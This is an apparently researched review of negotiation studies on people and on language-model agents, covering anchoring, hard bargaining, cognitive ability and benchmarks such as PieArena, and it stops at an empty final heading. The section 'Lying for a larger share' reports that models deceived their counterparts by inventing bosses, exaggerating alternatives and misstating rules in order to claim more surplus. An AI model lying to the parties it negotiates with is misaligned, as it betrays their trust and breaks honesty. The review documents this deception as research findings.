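Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two studies of how accurately negotiators judged the other party's interests. At the start, most participants mistakenly expected those interests to be completely opposed to their own, a belief that can hide a good trade. Researchers call this the fixed-pie error, because a person who makes it treats the surplus as a fixed amount to fight over.

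The error makes a logrolling trade look like an unreasonable demand. In the two-issue example, if A assumes that B has the same priorities as A, A will expect a trade that gives A all of issue one and B all of issue two to cut B's score from 50 to 30. A then has no reason to propose the trade except as a hard bargain, even though it would raise B's score to 70.

Thompson and Hastie distinguished this misjudgment of priorities from an "incompatibility error", in which two people want the same thing on an issue and don't realize it. For example, a recruiter and a candidate may both prefer the Boston office but settle on New York, each thinking this is a concession to the other. A substantial number of participants missed compatible interests like these and settled for worse agreements. The two errors were unrelated, so a person who avoids one may still make the other.

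Many negotiators corrected their beliefs during the talks, and those who did so early earned higher payoffs than those who did so late. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases* (1990), Thompson and Hastie analyzed what negotiators said when thinking aloud. After five minutes, the more accurate negotiators already saw the situation differently from the biased ones. Starting with the wrong belief did little harm if a negotiator dropped it quickly. The higher payoffs may partly reflect claiming, though, since knowing the other side's priorities helps a negotiator claim value as well as create it.

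Taking a side, as well as lacking intelligence, can lead people to miss these opportunities. In *They saw a negotiation* (Thompson, 1995), neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators themselves to notice compatible interests. Greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate but made observers who had taken a side less accurate.

Negotiators can learn each other's priorities by talking about them. In the simulated job negotiations in *Social Motives in Negotiation*, pairs reached high joint gains by exchanging more information about priorities and arguing less. Negotiators can also learn priorities from each other's offers. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier studies and found that pairs who often made offers covering several issues at once achieved higher joint gains, even after controlling for how much information they shared. In a second study, senior managers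 with little trust in the other side made more of these offers. Those who also considered the package as a whole rather than issue by issue judged the other side's interests more accurately and achieved higher joint gains.

Package offers therefore partly resolve the negotiator's dilemma, because the replies reveal priorities without anyone having to state them. Comparing packages and drawing inferences from refusals takes mental effort, so one might expect more capable negotiators to be better at it.

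### Caring about the other side without giving in

Goodwill helps a pair create value only under certain conditions. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) used 28 studies to compare two theories. Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition predicts that "prosocial" negotiators, who care about both sides' results, will do better together than "egoistic" ones, who care only about their own. Dual concern theory, developed by Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin, predicts this only when the negotiators are also reluctant to lower their own demands ("resistance to yielding").

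The results supported dual concern theory. Prosocial negotiators argued less, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes than egoistic ones, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown. The studies in which resistance was unknown are weaker evidence for the theory, because their participants may not have been reluctant to yield.

A likely explanation is that two accommodating people stop too soon, since A and B have little reason to look further if both are happy with the even split. If each politely insists on more than 50 points, they have to look for the logrolling trade. Some stubbornness can therefore help negotiators create value as well as claim it.

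*Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner, 2020), a meta-analysis, found that people with more difficult goals got better individual results in both distributive and integrative negotiations. Making the goals more specific had no detectable effect on individual results. In negotiations over several issues, some of the improvement may have come from a larger surplus to divide.

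### Opening offers

The best-known human research on claiming value concerns first offers. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better outcome. First offers also strongly predicted final prices. The advantage disappeared when the recipient focused on information that contradicted the offer, such as the opener's alternatives or reservation price, or the recipient's own target. For example, a buyer who asks what the seller would do without a deal is thinking about how low the price could go, so the seller's first offer has less influence.

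In HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Galinsky explains anchoring by its effect on attention. A high list price makes estate agents think about a house's spacious rooms and new roof, while a low one makes them think about its small yard and old furnace.

The largest review so far is by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, who combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They report most results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Positive numbers in the table are good for the person making the offer:

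| Comparison | Effect (g) | Estimates after correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Value claimed: first movers against second movers | 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Value claimed: ambitious against moderate openings | 1.14 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Reaching a deal: ambitious against moderate openings | −0.42 | no bias found |
| Recipient's satisfaction: ambitious against moderate openings | −0.40 | −0.34 |

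Journals are less likely to print studies that find no effect. After correcting for this publication bias, the benefit of making the first offer may be close to zero. The evidence for making an ambitious first offer is stronger, though one of the two corrected estimates is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The most robust result is a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the opening offer and the final outcome, which stays at 0.37 or above after correction.

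Ambitious openings also led to more impasses, but this finding rests on only 13 effects from seven studies of negotiations over a single price. Earlier researchers often excluded impasses, as Petrowsky and colleagues point out, so the large gains from ambitious openings apply to negotiators who reached a deal.

Opening offers matter less in negotiations with compatible issues or room for trades. Their correlation with the outcome was 0.42 in these negotiations and 0.67 in purely distributive ones. The person who makes the first offer in them can misjudge what to ask for and may reveal preferences that the other side exploits. Some earlier experiments found that moving first was a disadvantage in negotiations with compatible issues or room for trades, but on average it was not.

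Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments with 2,121 people. In one, each participant was buying a pharmaceutical plant for at most $25 million and received an opening demand of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the other, participants negotiated several issues in the sale of a café. Higher demands drew higher counteroffers but also made buyers angrier and more likely to expect an impasse. The experiments also raised doubts about Galinsky's explanation, since buyers who received higher demands reported thinking less about the plant's benefits. The researchers suggest that anger may have interfered, and self-reports may not be a good way to detect an anchor's influence.

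### Hard and soft bargaining

Opening high is one part of a hard bargaining style that also includes small concessions, threats and bluffs. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 34 studies of distributive negotiation, found that hard bargainers got better economic results (135 effects), while soft bargainers left people feeling better about the negotiation and each other (30 effects). In *Negotiation strategies*, a trade-press report on the research, Hüffmeier says that toughness works especially well when the parties can see each other, perhaps because dominance is easier to signal in person.

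Toughness can work in writing too. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* compared friendly and firm messages with the same first offer. Researchers posing as iPhone buyers on Craigslist, a classified-ads site, got larger discounts when they wrote firmly. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, warm buyers paid 15 percent more on average, according to a summary by HKUST (2022), a university in Hong Kong. Sharma pooled studies of emotion for a doctoral dissertation and found that negotiators who expressed negative emotions such as anger also won more concessions, but they lost trust and made the other side less willing to work with them again.

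These gains are easier to find when talks rarely collapse. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, argue that many experiments keep impasses artificially rare by penalizing them or implying that participants ought to agree. In their experiment, designed without this pressure, each of 173 participants played the buyer of a factory and chatted online with an experimenter posing as the seller. The buyer had an alternative costing €30 million and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so a deal was worth €18 million to the pair. The buyer opened at €11 million and the seller at €31 million.

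The talks ended in impasse 14 percent of the time when the seller matched each of the buyer's concessions in full, and 68 percent of the time when the seller gave back only a quarter of each concession. In two other conditions, the seller was stingy for half of the six rounds and generous for the rest. Impasse rates were about 33 percent when the stingy rounds came first and 30 percent when they came last. The total amount conceded seems to have mattered more than whether the seller appeared fair at the start.

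A rough calculation suggests that the stingy strategy cost the seller money. If the deals closed where the two sides' offers met, the price would have been €21 million with full matching and €27 million with quarter concessions, for a gain to the seller of €9 million or €15 million per deal. Including failed talks, the seller's average gain falls to about €7.7 million with full matching and €4.8 million with quarter concessions. Even if every buyer who accepted the stingy seller's terms had paid the full €30 million, the seller would have averaged only about €5.7 million.

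Mertes and colleagues paid every participant €15 whatever the outcome, so participants lost no money by walking away from an insulting offer. Real buyers might put up with such offers despite their anger, for example if their company badly needed the factory.

### What cognitive ability predicts

The closest human parallel to a more capable AI model is a person with greater cognitive ability. *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (Barry and Friedman, 1998), the one study that tested both kinds of negotiation separately, found that cognitive ability predicted joint gains but not individual share. It measured the ability of management students by their scores on the GMAT, a business-school admissions test.

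In the first study, Barry and Friedman had 184 pairs of students bargain only over the price of an industrial commodity. The seller could accept as little as $10 a unit, and the buyer could pay as much as $35. All but four pairs reached a deal. Ability correlated at 0.09 with the buyer's gain and 0.02 with the seller's, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. These figures imply that the gap between the two sides' ability scores correlated with the buyer's gain at only about 0.08, which would explain less than 1 percent of the variation in price. More able students were also no better at resisting an anchor.

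The students' target prices and personalities mattered more. Target prices correlated with gains at 0.57 for buyers and 0.60 for sellers, although the students reported their targets afterwards and may have adjusted them in hindsight. Extraverts tended to make counteroffers closer to the other side's opening offer, and extraverted buyers gained less. The average price was about $18 when an extraverted seller met an introverted buyer, compared with $23 when an introverted seller met an extraverted buyer. Agreeable students were also more susceptible to anchors, especially if they had low targets.

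The second study had 49 pairs of students negotiate a lease clause between a shopping-mall developer and a large store. They had to write their own terms, including how much space the store could sublet and which uses the lease would restrict. Two doctoral students rated each of the 43 agreements for its value to each side and for how well it met both sides' interests. The pair's combined ability correlated at 0.40 with the sum of the two value ratings and at 0.50 with the rating for meeting both sides' interests. Pairs in which both students had above-average ability did best, but having one able student also helped.

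More able developers produced better deals for the store they were negotiating with, with a correlation of 0.50, and if anything slightly worse deals for themselves. The store negotiator's ability made no clear difference to either side. Barry and Friedman think the smarter students understood what their opponents needed and could provide it without giving up much, but failed to get enough in return.

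The study is too small to settle the question. Its main correlation comes from 38 pairs, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. The raters also had to grade the agreements on a fixed curve, which ranks them without measuring how much value each one created. The two tasks differed in more than their potential for trades, because the price task gave students limits and alternatives they might otherwise have had to work out.

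A later experiment supports only part of the pattern. *Sense and sensibility* (Schlegel et al., 2018) found no relationship between general mental ability and results in a negotiation between an employee and a recruiter. Skill at recognizing emotions, however, predicted higher joint gains and higher gains for the counterpart. The developers' skill at understanding other people had also helped their counterparts.

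In a meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted negotiation outcomes, including individual economic value, joint economic value and both parties' satisfaction. They rejected the long-held consensus that individual differences hardly mattered. Thompson (1990) had concluded in a review, *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, that personality and individual differences seemed to play a minimal role, possibly because the participants were too alike.

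That is good evidence that ability matters, but a negotiator's individual economic value can rise because the surplus grew, even if their share of it stayed the same. A correlation between ability and individual value would therefore not show that smarter people are better at claiming value, unless the surplus was fixed.

### From students to AI agents

Most of the evidence comes from artificial settings. In the review by Petrowsky and colleagues, 366 of the 374 effects came from written scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises, and 357 came from one-time encounters. Of the 90 studies, 77 used samples from Western societies. Sharma and colleagues found that individual differences had stronger effects in field data than in the laboratory, so classroom studies may understate how much ability matters in real deals.

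Students in one management program also have a narrow range of ability, because they have all passed the same admissions process, and a narrow range weakens correlations. Barry and Friedman's students averaged about 600, with a standard deviation of about 60, on a test whose overall mean is around 500. Under the usual statistical correction, doubling the spread of ability would raise the correlation between ability and joint gains from 0.40 to about 0.66, and the buyers' correlation from 0.09 to only about 0.18.

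The correction assumes that the same relationship holds outside the range studied, which is doubtful for AI. Some models lose track of their own priorities, a problem that graduate students with written instructions seldom have. Others may estimate an opponent's limit from a few offers better than any student could. Either difference could make ability affect how much value a negotiator claims in ways that Barry and Friedman could not have observed. Zhu and colleagues have since tested a wider gap in ability directly by having MBA students negotiate with GPT-5.

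The use of role-plays is less of an obstacle to applying these results to AI, since most AI benchmarks also use fixed roles and scores. The results are a better guide to how a model will do on a benchmark than to how it will do in a real negotiation, such as buying a factory, where the negotiator has to work out the alternatives and someone has to keep dealing with the other party afterwards.

Ability and temperament are also easier to separate in people than in AI models. Barry and Friedman could examine the two traits more or less independently because the abler students in their study were only slightly less agreeable. Training a more capable model usually changes its temperament too. If the new model claims more value than the old one, it may be better at reasoning about its opponent, or it may just concede less readily.

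Anger seems to explain much of the human response to hard bargaining. In the factory experiment, buyers whose sellers made small concessions grew angrier and came to doubt that the seller wanted a deal, and many walked away from prices that would have left them better off. A language model might imitate that reaction, or it might accept any price below its limit. If it does the latter, hard bargaining would be much more profitable against AI agents than it was against people.

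## Business-school cases with AI models and students

Language models can play the same negotiation exercises as students, so their results can be compared directly. Zhu and colleagues built the PieArena benchmark from six cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. Each party gets private instructions with its BATNA and how it scores every possible term. The two exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. If they agree, each writes out the terms in a fixed format and a program calculates both scores. If the two versions don't match, or the terms break a rule of the case, the talks count as failed.

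The cases cover several kinds of bargaining:

- In SnyderMed and Hire Talent, a recruiter and a candidate settle salary, bonuses, start date, location, job assignment and benefits. Their interests conflict on some issues and align on others.
- In IP License, an inventor and a firm agree on an upfront payment and a bonus that the firm pays only if regulators approve the invention. The inventor is much more optimistic about approval, so a large bonus can benefit both.
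- In Service Quote and Main Street, the parties bargain over a single price.
- In Site Purchase, the parties have incompatible requirements and should walk away.

Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models, and 232 responded reliably. Of these, 149 walked away from Site Purchase in all six trial runs, and 20 of the 149 completed SnyderMed six times in a row with matching terms and a gain for both sides. After removing near-duplicates and adding newer releases, the researchers had 13 models, all from 2025. The screening tests had removed most weak negotiators, so the results offer little evidence about the step from failing at a multi-issue negotiation to managing one, where capability may matter most.

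### Creating value with a copy of oneself

To measure value creation, Zhu and colleagues had each model play both sides of SnyderMed 20 times and compared the results with those of 23 pairs of business-school students. The students' deals averaged 0.874 of the maximum surplus. Three models did significantly better: OpenAI's GPT-5 (0.960), Google's Gemini 3 Pro (0.953) and xAI's Grok 4 (0.943). Six did significantly worse, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.754). The comparison may slightly overstate the models' skill, because two copies of the same model negotiate in similar ways.

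Claude Opus 4.5 scored very close to 0.800 in almost every run, which suggests that its copies kept reaching much the same deal. Like accommodating people, they may have stopped looking for a better one too soon.

Arithmetic partly explains other models' results. In the multi-issue cases, Zhu and colleagues checked whether each model correctly reported its own score for the final deal. GPT-5 did so 99.6 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 only 5.4 percent. Grok 4 was right 93.5 percent of the time and Grok 3 only 15.3 percent. A model that can't add up its own points will struggle to compare packages. But scoring packages accurately does not guarantee finding a good one. OpenAI's o4-mini-high was right about 96 percent of the time and still averaged only 0.780 in SnyderMed.

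Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a planning aid that writes private notes before each message. One part summarizes the offers so far and infers what the other side wants, and another sets a goal for the round and drafts an offer. With the aid, Grok 3 rose from 0.854 to 0.962 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.800 to 0.903, and no model remained significantly below the students. The strongest models barely changed. GPT-5 went from 0.960 to 0.970 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.953 to 0.948.

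The planning prompt tells the model to look for logrolling trades. Some of the weaker models could evidently make such trades but didn't look for them unprompted. Note-taking alone produced significant gains in three of the 12 models tested, and adding the planning step raised that number to six.

These averages cover only the runs that ended in a valid agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in all 20 runs without the aid but in only 12 with it. Its average on completed deals rose from 0.754 to 0.860 with the aid, but if failed runs count as zero surplus, it fell to 0.516. With failed runs counted as zero, Grok 3's average also fell, from 0.81 to 0.72, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0.76 to 0.90. The average over all 13 models was 0.79 without the aid and 0.78 with it. Some of the failures may have been mistakes in writing down the terms rather than real deadlocks, but a user would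 lose the deal either way.

When failed runs count as zero, GPT-5 (0.91) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.95) still score higher than the students who didn't have the aid. Grok 4 drops to 0.85.

### Students against GPT-5

GPT-5 also negotiated directly against students in the Main Street case. The student sold a small property to GPT-5, and the two sides' limits left a surplus of $200,000 to divide. Zhu and colleagues analyzed 68 completed deals, balanced by who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had the planning aid. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus on average, about $120,500. Its share was 58 percent without the aid and 62 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

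The analysis excludes seven of the original 89 sessions because they ended without a deal. If those count as zero for both sides, GPT-5's average falls to roughly 56 percent of the $200,000 and the students' to 37 percent, so GPT-5 still leads.

The fixed roles are a more serious problem. GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no students negotiated this case with each other, so nobody knows how two equally skilled parties would have divided the money. In Service Quote, the other price-only case, Zhu and colleagues' estimates imply that two evenly matched models would split the surplus about 62 to 38 in favour of one role. A similar advantage for the buyer in Main Street could account for all of GPT-5's lead, while an advantage for the seller would mean that GPT-5 negotiated even better than its lead suggests.

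In Hire Talent, a seven-issue case, students took 53.8 percent of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2 percent. With only 40 deals in the analysis, this difference was not statistically significant. The students' true average share could plausibly be between about 45 and 63 percent.

One might conclude from the two cases that GPT-5 is good at claiming value but no better than a student at creating it. But the sessions differed in too many ways:

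| | Main Street | Hire Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Price only | Seven |
| Setting | In class | Take-home final assignment |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate |
| Coaching just before | None specific to the case | Multi-issue strategies |
| GPT-5's planning aid | In half the sessions | In every session |
| GPT-5's share of surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |

The students may have done better in Hire Talent because of the coaching, because they could take their time at home, or because the case suited them. The study's design does not distinguish between these explanations.

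The bigger problem is that both results are shares, which do not measure value creation. The pairs in Hire Talent created 51,070 points of surplus on average, but both parties produced that total together. To find out whether the students or GPT-5 contributed more, the researchers would have had to pair each with the same opponents and compare the total surplus.

### A leaderboard of claiming

Zhu and colleagues rank the models by cross-play, in which each model faced every other model six times in each role of three cases. The researchers estimate a skill score for each model from its shares of the surplus, using this formula:

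expected share = logistic(own skill − opponent's skill + speaking-order effect + role effect)

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any number into a share between 0 and 1, and zero gives an even split. GPT-5 came first across all three cases with a skill of 0.22, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 came last with −0.36. The difference of 0.58 gives GPT-5 an expected share of about 64 percent of the surplus against ERNIE if neither has an advantage from its role or from speaking first.

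The formula contains only shares, so the ranking rewards claiming value but not creating it, even in Hire Talent and IP License, where the parties can do both.

The table compares the models' surplus in mirror play with their ranks in cross-play. All the results are without the planning aid:

| Model | Surplus in mirror play | Rank by share, price-only | Rank by share, multi-issue |
|---|---|---|---|
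| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 7 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.902 | 10 | 11 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 9 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 | 12 | 9 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 4 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 11 | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.780 | 8 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 6 | 5 |

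The two skills are only loosely related. The rank correlation between mirror-play surplus and share is about 0.39 in the price-only case and 0.17 in the multi-issue cases. With 13 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Many models in the middle of the rankings also score too close together to tell apart.

Claude Opus 4.5's rank varied widely by measure. It created less surplus with a copy of itself than ten other models did with theirs, yet it ranked first by share in the multi-issue cases. It ranked third from last in haggling over a price, so general toughness probably doesn't explain its high share. It may have been good at protecting its priorities, or its opponents may have been bad at protecting theirs. When every model had the planning aid, Claude Opus 4.5's average share in the multi-issue cases fell from 59 to 51 percent.

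Rough comparisons between models from the same company suggest that value creation improves with capability more consistently than value claiming. Gemini 3 Pro created more surplus than the smaller and older Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.953 against 0.754), but the two were equally good at claiming value in the price-only case. GPT-5 created more surplus than GPT-4.1 (0.960 against 0.805) and also won a larger average share over price (63 against 52 percent). The later GPT-5.2 kept most of the improvement in surplus, at 0.924, but its share over price was only 51 percent.

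Barry and Friedman similarly found that cognitive ability predicted joint gains but not individual share, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) calls capability "the value-creation lever" in supply-chain bargaining. But a handful of models from a few companies is weak evidence, and GPT-5.2 may simply be more willing than GPT-5 to concede on price.

### Lying for a larger share

Some models claimed value by lying. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read the transcripts alongside both sides' private instructions and count false statements of fact. The count included invented bosses who had refused to approve a higher offer, exaggerated BATNAs, and denials of the case's rules. Extreme offers and vague remarks such as "budget is tight" did not count.

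Across the three cross-play cases, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32. Grok 4 told only 11, yet took a slightly larger share than most of its rivals.

Twelve of the 13 models lied more in the price-only case than in the multi-issue ones. o4-mini-high told 6 lies per 100 messages in the multi-issue cases and 47 in the price-only case. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 to 50, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 48 to 24. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators bargaining only over price have little to argue from except claims about costs, deadlines and rival quotes, which the other side can't check.

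To see whether lying helped negotiators get a larger share of the surplus, the researchers analyzed 3,270 multi-issue deals in which both sides gained. They compared the two parties' lie rates and "reputation", an average of scores that GPT-5.2 gave each party for integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. The analysis controlled for the models and the case. Relative to the opponent, one more lie per message was associated with a surplus share 3.23 percentage points higher, and a reputation score one unit higher was associated with a share 22.79 points lower.

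The second number looks much larger only because reputation is scored from 0 to 1. A gap of one full unit would be the difference between the worst possible score and a perfect one, and real gaps were far smaller. When the two parties differed by a typical amount (one standard deviation), lying more was associated with a gain of 1.86 points, and having a better reputation with a loss of 1.77.

Both effects are small compared with the differences between models, whose average shares in these cases ranged from about 37 to 59 percent. Gemini 3 Pro told about 41 more lies per 100 messages than Grok 4 in the multi-issue cases, but by this estimate the extra lies would gain it only 1.3 points.

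Cause and effect are also unclear. A model might lie more because it is bargaining aggressively in other ways, and that aggression might win the concessions. The reputation score partly measures the same behaviour, since the scoring instructions cap integrity at 35 out of 100 for clear deception and mark down threats and ultimatums. The analysis also excludes the price-only case, where lying was most common, and any deals that collapsed because one side stopped believing the other.

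The lie counts are uncertain, because eight AI judges agreed only weakly on them. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge because its counts came closest to those of two human readers on 96 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.755. GPT judges tended to find more lies in GPT models' messages than other judges did, but excluding each judge's ratings of models from its own family hardly changed the ranking.

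PieArena's reputation score is meant to capture whether an observer would want to do business with the negotiator again. But every negotiation in PieArena is a single encounter, so a model that gains extra points by lying never has to deal with a customer who has found out. In a repeated relationship, the same tactics could lose the model more than they gain.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations over price

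In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported on a Yale study that tested which of five leading AI models does best when two agents bargain. Yale's announcement did not name the models or the winner. The description matches the tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, April 2026), in which a mostly Yale team also ran 15,000 negotiations with five models.

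The tournament is separate from PieArena, with different authors and its own simulator. The models bargain only over the price of a single item, and neither is told the other's limit or whether a deal is possible. They send binding offers separately from ordinary messages, so a program can record every offer without interpreting the conversation. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model.

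The most successful model took the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then conceded until the other side agreed. In price-only bargaining, closing more worthwhile deals counts as creating value, so this model was best at both creating and claiming value.

Bergemann and colleagues explain this as price discrimination, or charging more to buyers who are willing to pay more. Suppose an item costs the seller $40, and the buyer's limit might be either $90 or $60. A seller who starts at $100 and comes down slowly might sell at $80 to the first buyer and at $55 to the second, gaining $40 or $15. A seller who goes straight to $70 and stays there gains $30 from the first buyer and loses the second. The slow approach works better as long as the buyer with the higher limit doesn't wait for the price to fall further.

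AI buyers with the most cautious bargaining style, which involved large early concessions, got the smallest share of the surplus and reached the fewest deals. This is possibly because a buyer that moves close to its limit early has little left to offer when the seller holds out.

The result differs from studies of people, in which ambitious openings won more value but also led to more impasses. The winner's later concessions may explain this difference, since people in the factory experiment walked away mainly from sellers who conceded very little. Language models may also be less likely than people to take offence. With only five models, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the opening from the winner's other strengths, such as judging when to concede.

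Stronger models took a similar share whether the item was cheap or expensive. Weaker ones did well only on expensive items, where the gap between the two sides' limits was wide enough that they could make mistakes and still do well. A weak agent that looks competent when the surplus is large may therefore do badly when it is small.

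## Bargaining games with a known best outcome

Some bargaining games are simple enough for researchers to calculate the best possible result, and sometimes also what perfectly rational players would do. They can then measure separately how much surplus a pair lost and how it divided the rest. In the largest study of this kind, stronger language models wasted less of the surplus but took longer to agree. How they divided the surplus depended heavily on which company made them and how patient they were instructed to be.

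Computer scientists tested negotiating programs in similar ways before language models could bargain. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010, teams enter programs that exchange offers without knowing each other's preferences. The organizers know both sides' scoring rules, so they can work out which deals were efficient.

Early results with language models were mixed. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* that models with very light prompting bargained over a price broadly as economic theory predicts. Xia and colleagues (2024) reported in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* that larger models were not always better bargainers.

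### One quantity and one payment

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu of the University of Connecticut, covers 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

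The payment only moves money between the two sides, so the surplus depends on the quantity:

surplus = $60 × expected sales − $30 × quantity

One more unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering when its chance of selling is above 50 percent. The best order is therefore 80 units when demand is high, for a surplus of about $2,161, and 40 units when demand is low, for about $961. Ordering 60 units would lose 17 percent of that surplus when demand is high and 38 percent when it is low.

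A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because the seller would then settle for a smaller payment. Liang and Xu compare the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game. In this equilibrium, neither party could do better by changing its strategy, and each updates its beliefs correctly from the offers it sees. Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Lu worked out the equilibrium in 2015 for negotiations the seller opens, and Liang and Xu derived a version for those the buyer opens.

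A rational buyer who moves first gets a deal at once. If the seller moves first, a buyer with high demand accepts the opening offer, and a buyer with low demand refuses it and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement therefore takes 1.25 rounds on average. An impatient buyer with low demand may have to order slightly fewer than 40 units to prove that its demand is low, since a buyer with high demand would lose more by cutting its order.

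Rational players capture almost all the surplus in this game despite the buyer's secret. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because only one side has a secret and a worthwhile deal always exists.

The prompts gave the models every payoff formula but not the equilibrium strategy. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can calculate and bargain in a game it already understands, not whether it could work out what was at stake in a real negotiation.

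### What stronger models gained

Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model negotiated against a copy of itself 240 times:

| | Baseline | Mid-tier | Flagship | Rational players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks ending in agreement | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the best surplus | 91.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 100% |
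| Average rounds | 2.75 | 2.93 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Share of the best surplus after the cost of delay | 65.4% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 96.4% |
| Deals that lost money for one side | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | none |

Surplus rose with each higher model tier at all three companies. It went from 84.6 to 94.0 to 98.2 percent of the maximum for OpenAI's models, from 89.8 to 96.1 to 98.7 for Alibaba's, and from 98.7 to 99.1 to 99.8 for Google's.

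Tier does not reliably predict performance across companies, though. Google's baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, captured slightly more surplus than OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2. The baseline average is low because of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. They are the only two of the nine models that do not reason before answering, but they are also from the earliest generation, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements.

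Baseline models lost about 9 percent of the best possible surplus. Roughly 4 points came from poorly chosen quantities, 3 from failed talks and 2 from deals in which one side lost money. The flagship models lost about 1 percent, all from poorly chosen quantities.

The loss-making deals often resulted from simple miscalculations. In one, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this left "a small profit margin", although it could expect only $2,161 in sales. In another, a seller asked $900 for 45 units that cost $1,350 to make, and told the buyer that this covered its costs. Both sides had instructions in their prompts to refuse any deal that lost them money. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations produced such deals 36 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B's 20 percent, compared with 3 percent or less for each of the other seven models.

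Liang and Xu treat avoiding loss-making deals as part of creating value, but the buyer's mistake shows why it fits better under claiming value. The pair created all the available surplus because forty units was the best order quantity, yet the buyer lost $239 while the seller gained $1,200. The study's figures imply that even the baseline models' loss-making deals produced about 91 percent of the maximum surplus on average. A measure of joint welfare would therefore barely show the problem, even though a user whose agent signs such a deal is worse off than with no deal.

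The flagships' lead disappears when delay shrinks the payoff. Liang and Xu gave each party a discount factor, the measure of patience in Rubinstein's model, and told both agents the two factors. A buyer with a factor of 0.4 keeps 16 cents of each dollar by the third round. The models still took about three rounds on average and lost 21 to 34 percent of the best surplus to delay, depending on the parties' patience. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, fell from 98.7 percent of the best surplus to 50.8 percent, the lowest of the nine models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 79.3 percent.

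The extra rounds were useful because sellers who opened proposed about 60 units on average, midway between the two correct answers, and then had to find out whether to raise or lower the quantity. Stronger models seem to have spent longer searching for the right quantity instead of settling for an early guess.

Whether this was a mistake depends on how much each extra round reduces the value of a deal. Language models exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses from delay. If delay barely reduces a deal's value, the flagships' higher surplus is a real advantage. But the prompts told the agents to maximize their discounted profits, and by that standard the flagship pairs did no better than the baseline pairs.

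GPT-5.2 finished faster with high reasoning effort than with low, averaging 2.53 rounds instead of 2.95, and it captured 78.5 percent of the discounted surplus instead of 70.7 percent. The undiscounted surplus and its division did not change by more than chance could explain. In this test, extra reasoning created more value by saving time, but did not clearly help either role claim more of it.

### Who got the surplus

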